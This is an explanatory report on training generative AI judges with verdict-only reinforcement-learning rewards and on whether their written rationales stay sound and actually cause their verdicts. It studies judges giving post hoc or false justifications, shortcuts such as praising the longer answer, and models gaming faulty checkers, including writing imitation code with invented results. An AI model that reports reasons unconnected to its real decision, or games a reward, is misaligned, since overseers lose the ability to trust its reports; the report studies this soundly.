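# Training AI judges on verdicts alone, and what happens to their stated reasons

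## What is a generative judge, and what is it rewarded for?

A generative judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers to it, writes out reasons for preferring one of them (its rationale), and then names the better answer (its verdict). It is also called a generative reward model, because its verdicts often serve as the reward for training a second language model. Since 2025 the usual way to train such a judge has been reinforcement learning, in which a program compares the verdict with a stored label and rewards a match. The rationale receives no separate reward. Training can therefore produce a judge that gives good verdicts without anyone having checked whether its reasons are true or whether they influenced the verdict.

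### From scores to written reasons

The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt $x$, two answers $y_a$ and $y_b$, and a label $l$ that marks one answer as better. In the classic case, a person read both answers and chose the better one. Preference pairs became important through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. They then fit a reward model to preference pairs. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

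The traditional reward model outputs one number $r(x,y)$ per answer. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two such numbers into a prediction about which answer people will prefer:

$$p(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelled choices as probable as possible.

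A scalar model of this kind doesn't explain why it scored one essay 3.1 and another 2.4. It also returns the same number every time it scores the same answer, so sampling it repeatedly and taking a vote gains little, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. They distinguish scalar models from semi-scalar models, which write a critique and also output a number, and from generative models, which write only text from which a program extracts the score. They also distinguish pointwise judges, which score each answer, from pairwise judges, which pick the better answer.

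The first generative judges needed no special training. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to compare two chatbot answers. Excluding ties, its verdicts matched those of human experts 85% of the time on their test questions, while the experts matched one another 81% of the time. The paper lists explainability as one of two key benefits of such judges, because they provide explanations as well as scores. Zheng and colleagues assumed this benefit; their experiments measured agreement on verdicts. Some of their results also gave readers reason to doubt the explanations. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24%.

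Zheng and colleagues also trained a judge of their own. They fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, on users' votes between chatbot answers, and reported promising preliminary results. Two 2024 papers trained judges to write out their reasoning before the verdict. In one of them, *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to check a single mathematical solution by writing a step-by-step rationale and then "Yes" or "No". Using such a verifier to choose among candidate solutions raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. When Zhang and colleagues collected training rationales by sampling many and keeping those that ended in the right verdict, the ones they kept were often poor, because a guess between yes and no is right half the time. They got better rationales when the model writing them could see a correct reference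 solution.

Mahan and colleagues trained judges on preference pairs, both with and without written reasoning. One method fine-tuned on rationales that led to the labelled verdict. Another, called post-rationalization, gave a model the label first and asked it for reasoning that led to that label. On held-out pairs from the same dataset as the training data, a judge that output only a choice was about as accurate as the best judge that reasoned first, at 73 to 74%. Fine-tuning on the filtered rationales alone gave 67.4%, no better than the untrained model prompted to reason. Generative judges were more attractive for unfamiliar kinds of prompt, where Mahan and colleagues report large gains over Bradley–Terry models.

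Researchers began training judges with reinforcement learning in the spring of 2025, after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had shown how well simple rule-based rewards worked for mathematics. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM, a pointwise judge that writes its own principles before applying them. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained small judges that reason and then score both answers from 1 to 10. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first trained its judge to imitate the reasoning of stronger models, then applied reinforcement learning. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) used no example reasoning as training data and let the judge develop its own reasoning to reach the label. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did much the same with synthetic pairs.

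*Reward Reasoning Model* compares its reasoning judge with a control, DirectJudge, which has the same starting models and training data but doesn't reason before giving a verdict. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored 98.3% on the reasoning questions of a standard benchmark, and the control scored 90.9%. The control did better on ordinary chat (96.1% against 94.7%) and on hard chat questions (85.1% against 81.1%). Written reasoning seems to help when there is something to work out, but a judge can apparently do without it otherwise.

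### The verdict-only reward

Write $\hat l$ for the judge's verdict. The reward that these judges share, in its simplest form, is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat l = l,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The judge writes a long text, and a program extracts the verdict from the end. The formula for the reward $R$ uses nothing else from the text. Averaged over many pairs, $R$ is label accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels. The five judges of 2025 differ in the details.

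| Judge | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | +1 | −1 | none |
| RM-R1 | +1 | −1 | none |
| Reward Reasoning Model | +1 | −1 | none |
| J1 | 1 | 0 | reward for being right in both orders of the answers |
| JudgeLRM | +2 | −1.5 | format; closeness of the scores to the labelled scores; size of the gap between them |

JudgeLRM calls part of its reward formula a content reward, but this part depends only on the pair of scores the judge gives. The judge can gain up to 1 point for matching the labelled scores exactly and 0.2 for separating the answers at least as widely as the label does. No term depends on what the reasoning says. In a side experiment, JudgeLRM added 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the judge's F1 score, a measure of its agreement with human labels, fell from 75.1 to 71.3. RM-R1 and J1 both tried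 format rewards and saw no clear benefit.

All five teams optimised their rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second model to estimate how much reward to expect on each prompt, so that the learner can tell a good result from an easy question. GRPO gets that estimate more cheaply. For every prompt it samples a group of $G$ outputs from the model in training, here $G$ complete judgments of the same pair, and compares each reward with the group's average:

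$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of output $i$. Training raises the probability of every token in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, within limits that keep each step small and the model close to a reference version. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the model learning "to become more like the answers marked as correct".

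Suppose a judge writes eight judgments of one pair and six reach the labelled verdict. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each of the six gets an advantage of about +0.58, regardless of its rationale, and each of the other two gets about −1.73. Within each judgment, the first word of the rationale gets the same advantage as the verdict. Rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale. If all eight judgments are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes for GRPO in general.

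*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with process supervision, in which a separate model scores each reasoning step and each token is credited with the rewards for its own step and all later steps. The judges in the table use the outcome version. In January 2026, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described reinforcement learning on preference labels as the mainstream way to train a generative judge, a practice the paper aims to change. Some newer judges add other terms to the reward. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, rewards the quality of a simulated discussion as well as the outcome.

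### Where the labels come from

A match with the label means different things in different datasets, and it shows agreement with people only where people supplied the labels. Whitehouse and colleagues had a language model alter the instructions in 17,000 real user prompts and answer the altered versions, then used each of those answers as the losing one in a pair. For 5,000 other prompts, all from mathematics, the losing one was a solution with the wrong final answer. JudgeLRM learned from scores that GPT-4 assigned. *Reward Reasoning Model* combined an existing preference dataset, labels from GPT-4o, and pairs in which a program had verified that one answer was correct and the other wrong.

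Five datasets recur in the research on rationales:

- HelpSteer3 contains preference pairs together with critiques that human annotators wrote, which makes it possible to compare a judge's reasons with theirs.
- RewardBench 2 is the successor to RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 pairs covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.
- RM-Bench has about 4,000 samples that test whether a judge notices small differences in content and resists differences in style.
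- JudgeBench consists of 620 difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and many studies use the 350 whose answers come from GPT-4o.
- PPE-Preference, one half of a suite called Preference Proxy Evaluations, holds about 10,200 human votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, on answers by 20 models in more than 121 languages.

The other half of that suite, PPE Correctness, pairs right answers with wrong ones on questions that a program can check. Training raised the accuracy of J1's 70-billion-parameter version from 65.7% to 72.9% on PPE Correctness, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on PPE-Preference. J1 was trained on artificial pairs, so the difference may be due as much to its training data as to human taste. Still, an overall accuracy figure can average over two rather different tasks.

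### Five properties of a rationale

People who praise a judge's reasoning may mean any of five things. A rationale may persuade its readers. It may be sound, meaning that its claims about the answers are true and its inferences hold. It may give the reasons that people give. It may imply its verdict, so that anyone who accepted all of it would have grounds to choose the same answer. And it may be load-bearing, meaning that the reasoning causes the verdict, so changing it would change the verdict.

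A user asks who flew on Apollo 11 and which of them walked on the Moon. Answer A names Armstrong, Aldrin and Collins, and says that Armstrong and Aldrin walked on the Moon. Answer B is three times as long, names the same crew, describes the rocket, and says that all three men walked on the Moon. Human annotators prefer A because B is wrong about Collins, who stayed in orbit.

Suppose a judge picks A and falsely writes that B "omits Aldrin from the crew, a serious error in a question about the crew". The remark is specific and confident, would support the verdict if it were true, and would persuade a reader who didn't look back at B. Wang and colleagues illustrate their paper with a similar case, in which a judge calls two answers about the French Revolution factually correct and prefers one for its structure. The human critique prefers the same answer, but because the other contains historical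 errors.

The judge might instead write that A keeps to the question while B spends half its length on the rocket. This is sound and gives some reason to prefer A, but it misses the annotators' reason. Such a verdict is a case of spurious correctness, because it matches the label but its rationale misses the decisive reasons in a reference. A rationale can also match the annotators' reasons without being sound. If the annotators had believed that Collins walked on the Moon, a judge could have reproduced their reasons perfectly and been wrong.

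A third rationale consists of two true claims, that both answers name the crew correctly and that both are clearly written, followed by the verdict that A is better. The verdict doesn't follow, because the claims support B equally well.

A judge might, on pairs like this one, pick whichever answer it sees first. If A comes first, the judge could write that B wrongly puts Collins on the lunar surface and that A gets this right. This rationale is true and persuasive, it matches what the annotators said, and it implies the verdict. But it is also a post hoc justification, a set of reasons composed to fit a verdict reached on other grounds. If B comes first, the same judge picks B and praises its fuller account of the mission. Zheng and colleagues show a real instance in which GPT-4 called an answer by GPT-3.5 more detailed and superior when it came first, but preferred the other answer when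 they swapped the two.

Conversely, a judge's stated reason can be false and still determine its verdict. Another judge misreads A, writes that A leaves Collins out of the crew, and picks B. If we delete that sentence and let the judge continue from the edited text, it picks A.

This last kind of test works because a language model generates each token from all the tokens before it. A rationale that precedes the verdict can therefore always influence it, but whether it does is an empirical question. Before generative judges existed, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg consider that a plausible but unfaithful explanation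 may be the worst case, for instance when a court relies on a model's stated grounds for predicting that a defendant will reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's prediction was correct.

Persuasiveness means the same thing as plausibility. Load-bearing is close to faithfulness but slightly narrower, since it concerns what causes the verdict, not whether the text describes everything that went on inside the model. Both pairs of terms lead to the same practical rule. Jacovi and Goldberg state bluntly that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness. A person who could tell by reading whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring how useful an explanation is doesn't show whether it is faithful either.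 They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

The same caution applies to two figures from Zheng and colleagues, who showed human voters GPT-4's judgment when the voters had disagreed with it. The voters called the judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. These figures show that the judgments persuade people, but they don't show how many of the changes were improvements or what produced GPT-4's verdicts.

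Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation method might be faithful enough on one task, or for some inputs, and fail elsewhere. The same seems likely for judges. A rationale could well affect the verdict when the judge has to check a calculation, but not when it compares two condolence messages. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the conclusions of these tests can vary across tasks and models.

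The vocabulary can also be misleading. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) divides faithfulness into causality, meaning that each step follows logically from the steps before it, and coverage, meaning that no essential step is missing. Both are useful tests of a piece of reasoning, but neither tests whether the reasoning caused the answer. In this report's terms, causality in that sense is part of soundness.

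### The thinking trace and the stated rationale

Many recent judges start from reasoning models, which write a long thinking trace before their answer. The trace may contain false starts, recalculations and changes of mind. The stated rationale follows, as a tidier comparison of the answers, and then the verdict. Judges differ in how much of the trace and rationale they produce. JudgeLRM is prompted to put step-by-step reasoning inside one pair of tags and two bare scores inside another, so its reasons can appear only in the trace. RM-R1, by contrast, is prompted to write criteria, an evaluation that quotes or paraphrases both answers, and a final choice. Wang and colleagues call the critiques the "process" and explicitly exclude the full reasoning.

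The difference between the trace and the rationale matters for any claim that a judge's reasons are post hoc. A judge might write in its trace that response B is longer and more thorough, settle on B, and then write a rationale about clarity and tone. The rationale appears before the stated verdict, but the judge wrote it after choosing B. If a researcher rewrites the rationale and leaves the trace in place, the verdict may not change, because the trace still favours B. If the researcher rewrites the trace instead, both the verdict and the rationale may change. For the same judge and the same pair of responses, the first result would suggest that the judge's reasons don't affect its verdict, and the second would suggest that they do.

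## Why can a verdict reward leave the reasons unsupervised?

Training changes the probability of everything a judge writes, including its rationale. But a verdict-only reward depends only on whether the verdict matched the label. The more often bad reasons lead to correct verdicts, the less the reward reflects the quality of the rationale.

### What the reward measures on average

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, derive the expected value of a verdict-only reward. Write $q$ for a prompt with its two answers, $c$ for the text before the verdict, and $\pi(c,\hat l \mid q)$ for the probability that the judge writes $c$ and then gives the verdict $\hat l$. With a reward of 1 for matching the label $l$ and 0 otherwise,

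$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_{c}\sum_{\hat l}\pi(c,\hat l\mid q)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat l=l] = \sum_{c}\pi(c,l\mid q) = \pi(l\mid q)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\hat l=l]$ is zero for every judgment with the wrong verdict. Summing the probabilities of the remaining judgments over all possible rationales $c$ gives $\pi(l\mid q)$, the total probability of the correct verdict, which doesn't depend on any particular $c$. If the rewards are +1 and −1 instead, the expected reward is $2\pi(l\mid q)-1$, which depends on the same probability.

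Suppose two judges compare the two answers about Apollo 11, where B is wrong about Collins, and each picks A 90% of the time. When they pick A, one always names the error, while the other always gives the reason that A is "clearer". Both have an expected verdict reward of 0.9. In Sun and colleagues' terms, two judges can have the same distribution of verdicts, $\pi(l\mid q)$, and very different distributions of rationales given the correct verdict, $\pi(c\mid q,l)$.

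This gap is older than generative judges. *STaR* (2022) introduced a method that trains a model on its own rationales for questions with known answers, keeping those that ended in the right answer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) points out that such a model reaches a global optimum on the training set once it has memorised, for each question, one rationale that leads to the right answer. The rationales don't have to be good to meet that condition.

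GRPO doesn't fill the gap, since all the tokens of a judgment share one advantage $A$. An appendix by Wang and colleagues splits the probability of a judgment into the probability of the critique and the probability of the verdict given the critique, and marks only the verdict's part as supervised. Strictly speaking, both parts receive the advantage:

$$A\,\nabla\log\pi(c,\hat l\mid q) = A\,\nabla\log\pi(c\mid q) + A\,\nabla\log\pi(\hat l\mid q,c)$$

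So training acts on the rationale, but $A$ depends only on verdicts. If a judge falsely writes that B omits Aldrin and then picks A, the false sentence becomes more probable along with the verdict. Sampling many judgments can partly correct this. On average, a claim becomes more probable if the judgments containing it reach the labelled verdict more often than the judge's other judgments of the same pair. A false claim therefore becomes less probable only if it tends to lead to wrong verdicts, or at least to occur alongside them.

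### Lucky verdicts

A judge guessing between two answers is right half the time, whereas faulty working in open-ended mathematics seldom produces the right number. Wang and colleagues base their case against verdict-only rewards mainly on this contrast, and *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for supervising critiques.

Suppose that 40% of a judge's rationales are sound and lead to the correct verdict 95% of the time, while the other 60% are unsound and lead to the correct verdict 60% of the time. The judge is then right in $0.4\times0.95+0.6\times0.60=0.38+0.36=0.74$ of cases. Of the rewarded judgments, $0.36/0.74$, or 49%, have an unsound rationale. If the unsound rationales did no better than a coin toss, the figure would still be 44%. If they led to the correct answer only 1% of the time, as might be realistic for open-ended mathematics, the figure would fall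 to $0.006/0.386$, or 1.6%.

Developers who train models on mathematics know the problem from multiple-choice questions. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 either discarded such questions or rewrote them without the options. Wang and colleagues note that a pairwise comparison can't be rewritten without its options. Asking the judge for scores from 1 to 10 doesn't help if the reward depends only on which score is higher.

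Guo and colleagues model the chance that unsound reasoning picks the right one of $n$ options as

$$(1-\lambda)\,s+\frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of pure guessing, and $s$ is the model's tendency to prefer the right option despite its bad reasoning. The 60% in the example would result if half the unsound rationales ended in a coin toss and the other half favoured the right answer 70% of the time. The number of options isn't the only factor in the formula, since a wrong option that bad reasoning tends to favour lowers $s$, possibly to well below one half.

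To test this, Guo and colleagues cut ten-option exam questions down to two options and trained two models on them with GRPO. When the wrong option was the one each model was least likely to choose, the models later scored 49.4% and 39.9% on ten-option questions. When it was the one each was most likely to choose, they scored 53.2% and 47.0%. Training on all ten options gave 58.6% and 50.1%, although part of that advantage came from training and testing in the same format. These scores measure accuracy, not whether the reasoning became sound, but they suggest that preference pairs are more useful for training when the losing answer is plausible than when it is obviously bad.

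Earlier work showed that a model learns less when its training examples include lucky answers. *STaR* warns that binary decisions "yield many poor rationales" and leaves the filtering of bad reasoning as an open problem. In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) applied the STaR method to true-or-false logic problems. Training on every rationale that reached the right answer brought no meaningful improvement. They then let the model call a theorem prover that allowed only valid inferences. Training on all the resulting solutions with right answers raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, but some of those solutions still ended in a guess. When they kept only solutions that the prover had certified to the end, accuracy reached 86%. These experiments used fine-tuning on filtered examples, so the result applies to GRPO only by analogy,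 because GRPO also makes failed judgments less likely.

### Mathematics and pairwise judging compared

Wang and colleagues looked for lucky verdicts in existing models. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each model's solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, with correct solutions. They also used it to compare each judge's critiques of the HelpSteer3 preference pairs with the human annotators' critiques. In mathematics, it was extremely rare for any of the models tested to reach a right answer with invalid working, but judges often reached the right verdict with a flawed critique.

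| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Flawed critiques among correct verdicts | The same, as a share of all verdicts | Correct verdicts among flawed critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 (7B) | 65.0% | 44.2% | 28.8% | about 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.6% | 27.0% | about 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.1% | 21.4% | about 54% |

The first two columns of figures come from the paper, and the other two follow from them. Wang and colleagues' wording leaves some doubt about whether 44.2%, 33.6% and 26.1% are shares of all verdicts or of correct ones. They are best read as shares of correct verdicts. The paper later writes the quantity as $P(\text{process}=0\mid\text{outcome}=1)$, the probability of a flawed critique given a correct verdict, and its introduction also speaks of a share of correct predictions. (The introduction puts that share at 20–30%, which is too low for two of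 the three judges.)

The last column shows an estimate of how often each judge was right when its critique was flawed. The paper found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, and for this estimate we assume they always did. The estimate is close to one half for all three judges, about what we would expect if they were more or less guessing when their reasons differed from the annotators'.

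The comparison uses "flawed" in two different senses, though. In mathematics, it means that the working is invalid. For judges, it means that their main arguments overlap too little with the annotators', as measured by a score that the paper later uses as a training reward. A judge with a true and relevant reason that the annotators didn't mention would count as flawed. The figures therefore show how often a correct verdict came with reasons unlike the annotators'. The share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons could be lower. It could also be higher, because annotators can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues checked the overlap score by hand on only 49 critiques, where Gemini's version agreed with their own labels 92% of the time. The contrast with mathematics is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

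### Does training favour sound reasoning anyway?

Rewarding some judgments that have unsound rationales doesn't necessarily make rationales worse. In the example above, 40% of all judgments have sound rationales, compared with 51% of the rewarded ones, so training should make sound rationales more common.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version of this. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does, and $u$ the share of unsound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages under GRPO are

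$$\text{sound: } \frac{u(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } -\frac{(1-u)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha>\beta$, sound reasoning gains. With $\alpha=0.95$, $\beta=0.60$ and $u=0.6$, the advantages are +0.48 and −0.32. With $\beta=0.01$, they are +1.16 and −0.77. Lucky verdicts weaken the pressure towards sound reasoning to about two fifths of its strength, but they don't reverse it.

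Wen and colleagues support the theorem with experiments in mathematics, where training made a model more likely to produce a correct answer with correct working. A smaller language model graded the working. The theorem assumes $\alpha>\beta$, and whether that holds for judges is in dispute.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow the same process over time. They treat the reward as an imperfect test that sometimes accepts bad outputs and sometimes rejects good ones. Applied to rationales, their equation is

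$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,u^2(1-u)^2,\qquad J=\alpha-\beta$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When $J$ is positive, unsound reasoning dies out eventually, and errors in the reward only slow this down. When $J$ is zero, training has no systematic effect on soundness, and when $J$ is negative, unsound reasoning takes over. Rad and colleagues saw the predicted reversal at $J=0$ when they trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. In the worked example $J$ is 0.35, against 0.94 with a 1% chance of luck. In the late stages of training, the judge would need about 2.7 times as many steps to reduce unsound rationales to a given level. The equation also implies that training can't create sound reasoning that the model never produces to begin with.

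All this assumes that unsound rationales share a single success rate. Suppose instead that in one tenth of the judgments the judge uses a shortcut, picking the longer answer and praising its thoroughness, and that this matches the label 80% of the time. The remaining unsound rationales match it 56% of the time, so the overall average is still 74%. Because the shortcut is above that average, it has an advantage of +0.14, and at first it becomes more common along with sound reasoning, while the other unsound rationales become less common. Once the judge's average accuracy passes 80%, the shortcut starts to decline too. It can permanently displace sound reasoning only if it predicts the labels at least as well.

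This calculation averages over pairs. On any single pair, picking the longer answer is always right or always wrong, so the outcome also depends on how the judge generalises across pairs.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* why averages can mislead. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers and built errors into the program that checked the answers. Random errors only delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues had found. Rewarding any output that contained a particular keyword did more damage. When the keyword was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly correct working, and their accuracy levelled off too early. When it was "python", they wrote imitation code with invented results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. The outcome depended mainly on how common the rewarded behaviour was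 before training and how compatible it was with correct answers. Alternating with a perfect checker usually didn't remove the rewarded habit, even where accuracy recovered, because the models learned to combine the habit with correct reasoning.

Their checker rewarded the keyword every time, whereas a judge's shortcut earns reward only when the resulting verdict matches the label. Existing habits probably matter for judges too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that three unrelated base models already produced the same wrong programs before any training, and that faulty tests then rewarded them. Likewise, a judge that already tends to praise length wouldn't have to discover that shortcut during training.

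### Checkable and subjective comparisons

Drift towards unsound rationales should therefore depend on how much better sound reasoning predicts the label than the best available shortcut does. When one answer contains a wrong calculation or a program that fails, a judge that finds the error will nearly always match the label, while length and tone are weak guides. Verdict-only training should then improve the rationales, or at least preserve them. It won't always, because a shortcut can also predict the label well, for example if the wrong solutions in a training set are usually shorter. Pairs that the judge always gets right don't push the rationales in either direction.

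On matters of taste, a judge that reasons is likely to be only slightly more accurate than one that uses a shortcut. The human experts in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed with one another 81% of the time. A judge that reasoned exactly like one of them would match another's labels about that often, and a shortcut that matched 75% of the labels would trail it by only six points. The chat results in *Reward Reasoning Model* also suggest this, since the control without reasoning did better. If reasoning adds nothing to accuracy, a reward for accuracy can't be expected to improve the reasoning.

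Disagreement among annotators isn't enough to cause drift. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random, the gap becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)(\alpha-\beta)$. Flipping 20% of the labels cuts a gap of 0.35 to 0.21, which slows learning without changing its direction. A shared preference among annotators for long or confident answers is more dangerous, because it makes a particular shortcut succeed more often. Verdict-only training on such labels could make a judge more accurate while making its rationales worse.

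## Do rationales get worse under verdict-only training?

Two papers from February 2026 compared judges before and after verdict-only training. In most of their comparisons, the trained judge's reasons were less like those that people or a stronger model gave for the same preference, while its verdicts stayed about as accurate or improved. One smaller judge hardly changed. Both papers score a rationale by its agreement with a reference rationale, so their results are better evidence of whether judges give the expected reasons than of whether those reasons are true.

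### Counting the reasons a judge shares with people

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the test in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* from the human critiques in HelpSteer3. (A different Wang team compared judging with mathematics.) GPT-5 split the annotators' explanations into single reasons, merged duplicates and dropped vague remarks, such as "perfectly helpful". The test, HelpSteer3-Atomic, has 1,000 pairs, 250 each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. Each pair has three to seven human reasons, 4.4 on average. The researchers read 93 of the lists of reasons and found them faithful to the original explanations.

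The judge under test lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Every judge must list the same number of reasons, for example five, so a long list brings no advantage. Another language model then compares the two lists. For human reason $i$ and judge's reason $j$ it gives a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. A full score requires the same fault with the same key evidence, and a vague complaint gets 0. Each reason can take part in only one match. Otherwise the single remark "A ignores the instructions" could count as finding three separate violations. Rationale consistency (RC) is the average share of the human reasons that the judge recovers:

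$$\mathrm{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|},\qquad S_k=\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

$H_k$ is the list of human reasons for pair $k$, and $\pi$ is a way of matching the two lists one to one.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for advertisements for "Tips", a game that relieves stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The annotators prefer answer B and give four reasons:

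- A never names the product, and B does.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
- A goes over 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both choose B. o3 recovers three of the four reasons: the missing name, the length of A's advertisements and the idea missing from B. o3-mini recovers none. Its stated reasons are B's emoji, its clearly labelled options and a heading, absent from A, that reads "Under 100 Characters", but o3-mini didn't count the characters.

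o3-mini's remark about the heading is true, though. It earns nothing because the annotators cared about the actual length, not about what the heading claimed. A score of 0 out of 4 therefore doesn't mean that a rationale consists of falsehoods. Nor do all the reasons on the human list support the human verdict, since the fourth one counts against the winner. A judge can raise its rationale consistency by conceding a fault in the answer it prefers.

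Wang and colleagues applied the measure to 19 models. Label accuracy was between about 76% and 82%, while rationale consistency ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4. o3-mini and o3 were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", which is an unfortunate term. In AI safety research, it usually means that a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Wang and colleagues mean only that a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Nothing in their experiments suggests that o3-mini has hidden aims or misleads anyone on purpose.

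The scores are at least reproducible. Two grading models, Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1, gave almost identical results ($R^2=0.983$). Wang and colleagues also built a second test, CW-Atomic, from 207 creative-writing comparisons with reasons from a different group of annotators. The judges ranked in a similar order on both tests (a rank correlation of 0.85), with some exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came first on CW-Atomic but not on HelpSteer3-Atomic.

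### Before and after training

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two judges from the same starting model, changing only the reward. One run rewarded only the verdict, while the other also rewarded agreement with the annotators' reasons. They then used DeepSeek-R1 to grade the rationale consistency of the starting model and both trained judges.

| | HelpSteer3-Atomic | Creative writing |
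|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| After verdict-only training | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| After training on verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

HelpSteer3-Atomic has 4.4 human reasons per pair. The number the verdict-only judge recovered fell from roughly 1.1 to 0.9 per pair, a loss of about a sixth. In creative writing, which wasn't in the training data, the loss was almost a third.

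Chance in the choice of test pairs probably doesn't explain the falls. Even if scores between 0 and 1 varied as much as possible, each fall would be about two standard errors. Chance in the training is harder to exclude, because the paper reports one judge for each reward and a second run might have given a different result.

During training, the two runs earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts. The researchers also tracked how well the reasons matched in the verdict-only run, though this had no effect on its reward. The match got steadily worse and ended about 24% below that of the other run, a decline that the reward curve alone would not have shown. Sun and colleagues' derivation allows for this outcome.

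### From cited faults to one-sided praise

Wang and colleagues call the change "rationale degeneration" and describe it by sorting the judge's reasons into three kinds. An evidence-grounded reason points to something in an answer, such as the location of an error. A criterion-grounded reason names a standard without saying where the answer fails it, as in "the code has a logical error". A generic reason could apply to almost any pair, as in "Response B is more detailed". Before training, most of the reasons were evidence-grounded. After verdict-only training, a larger share were criterion-grounded or generic. When the judge was also trained to match human reasons, 98.7% of its reasons were evidence-grounded.

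The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 check every reason for seven flaws:

| Flaw | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Style only | concerns format, length or tone, not content |
| Generic correctness | calls one answer more correct without evidence |
| Generic relevance | calls one answer more relevant without pointing to content |
| Single-sided praise | praises one answer without comparing it to the other |
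| Unfalsifiable | nobody could check it against the answers |
| Non sequitur | the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises |
| Contradiction | conflicts with another statement in the same rationale |

Single-sided praise rose most, from 17.8% of reasons to 62.0%. Reasons about style alone and unfalsifiable reasons also became more common. Wang and colleagues think the model "often decides the winner first and then praises it". They may be right, but the count can't establish this, because a judge could also compare the answers carefully in its thinking trace and then write down only the winner's merits.

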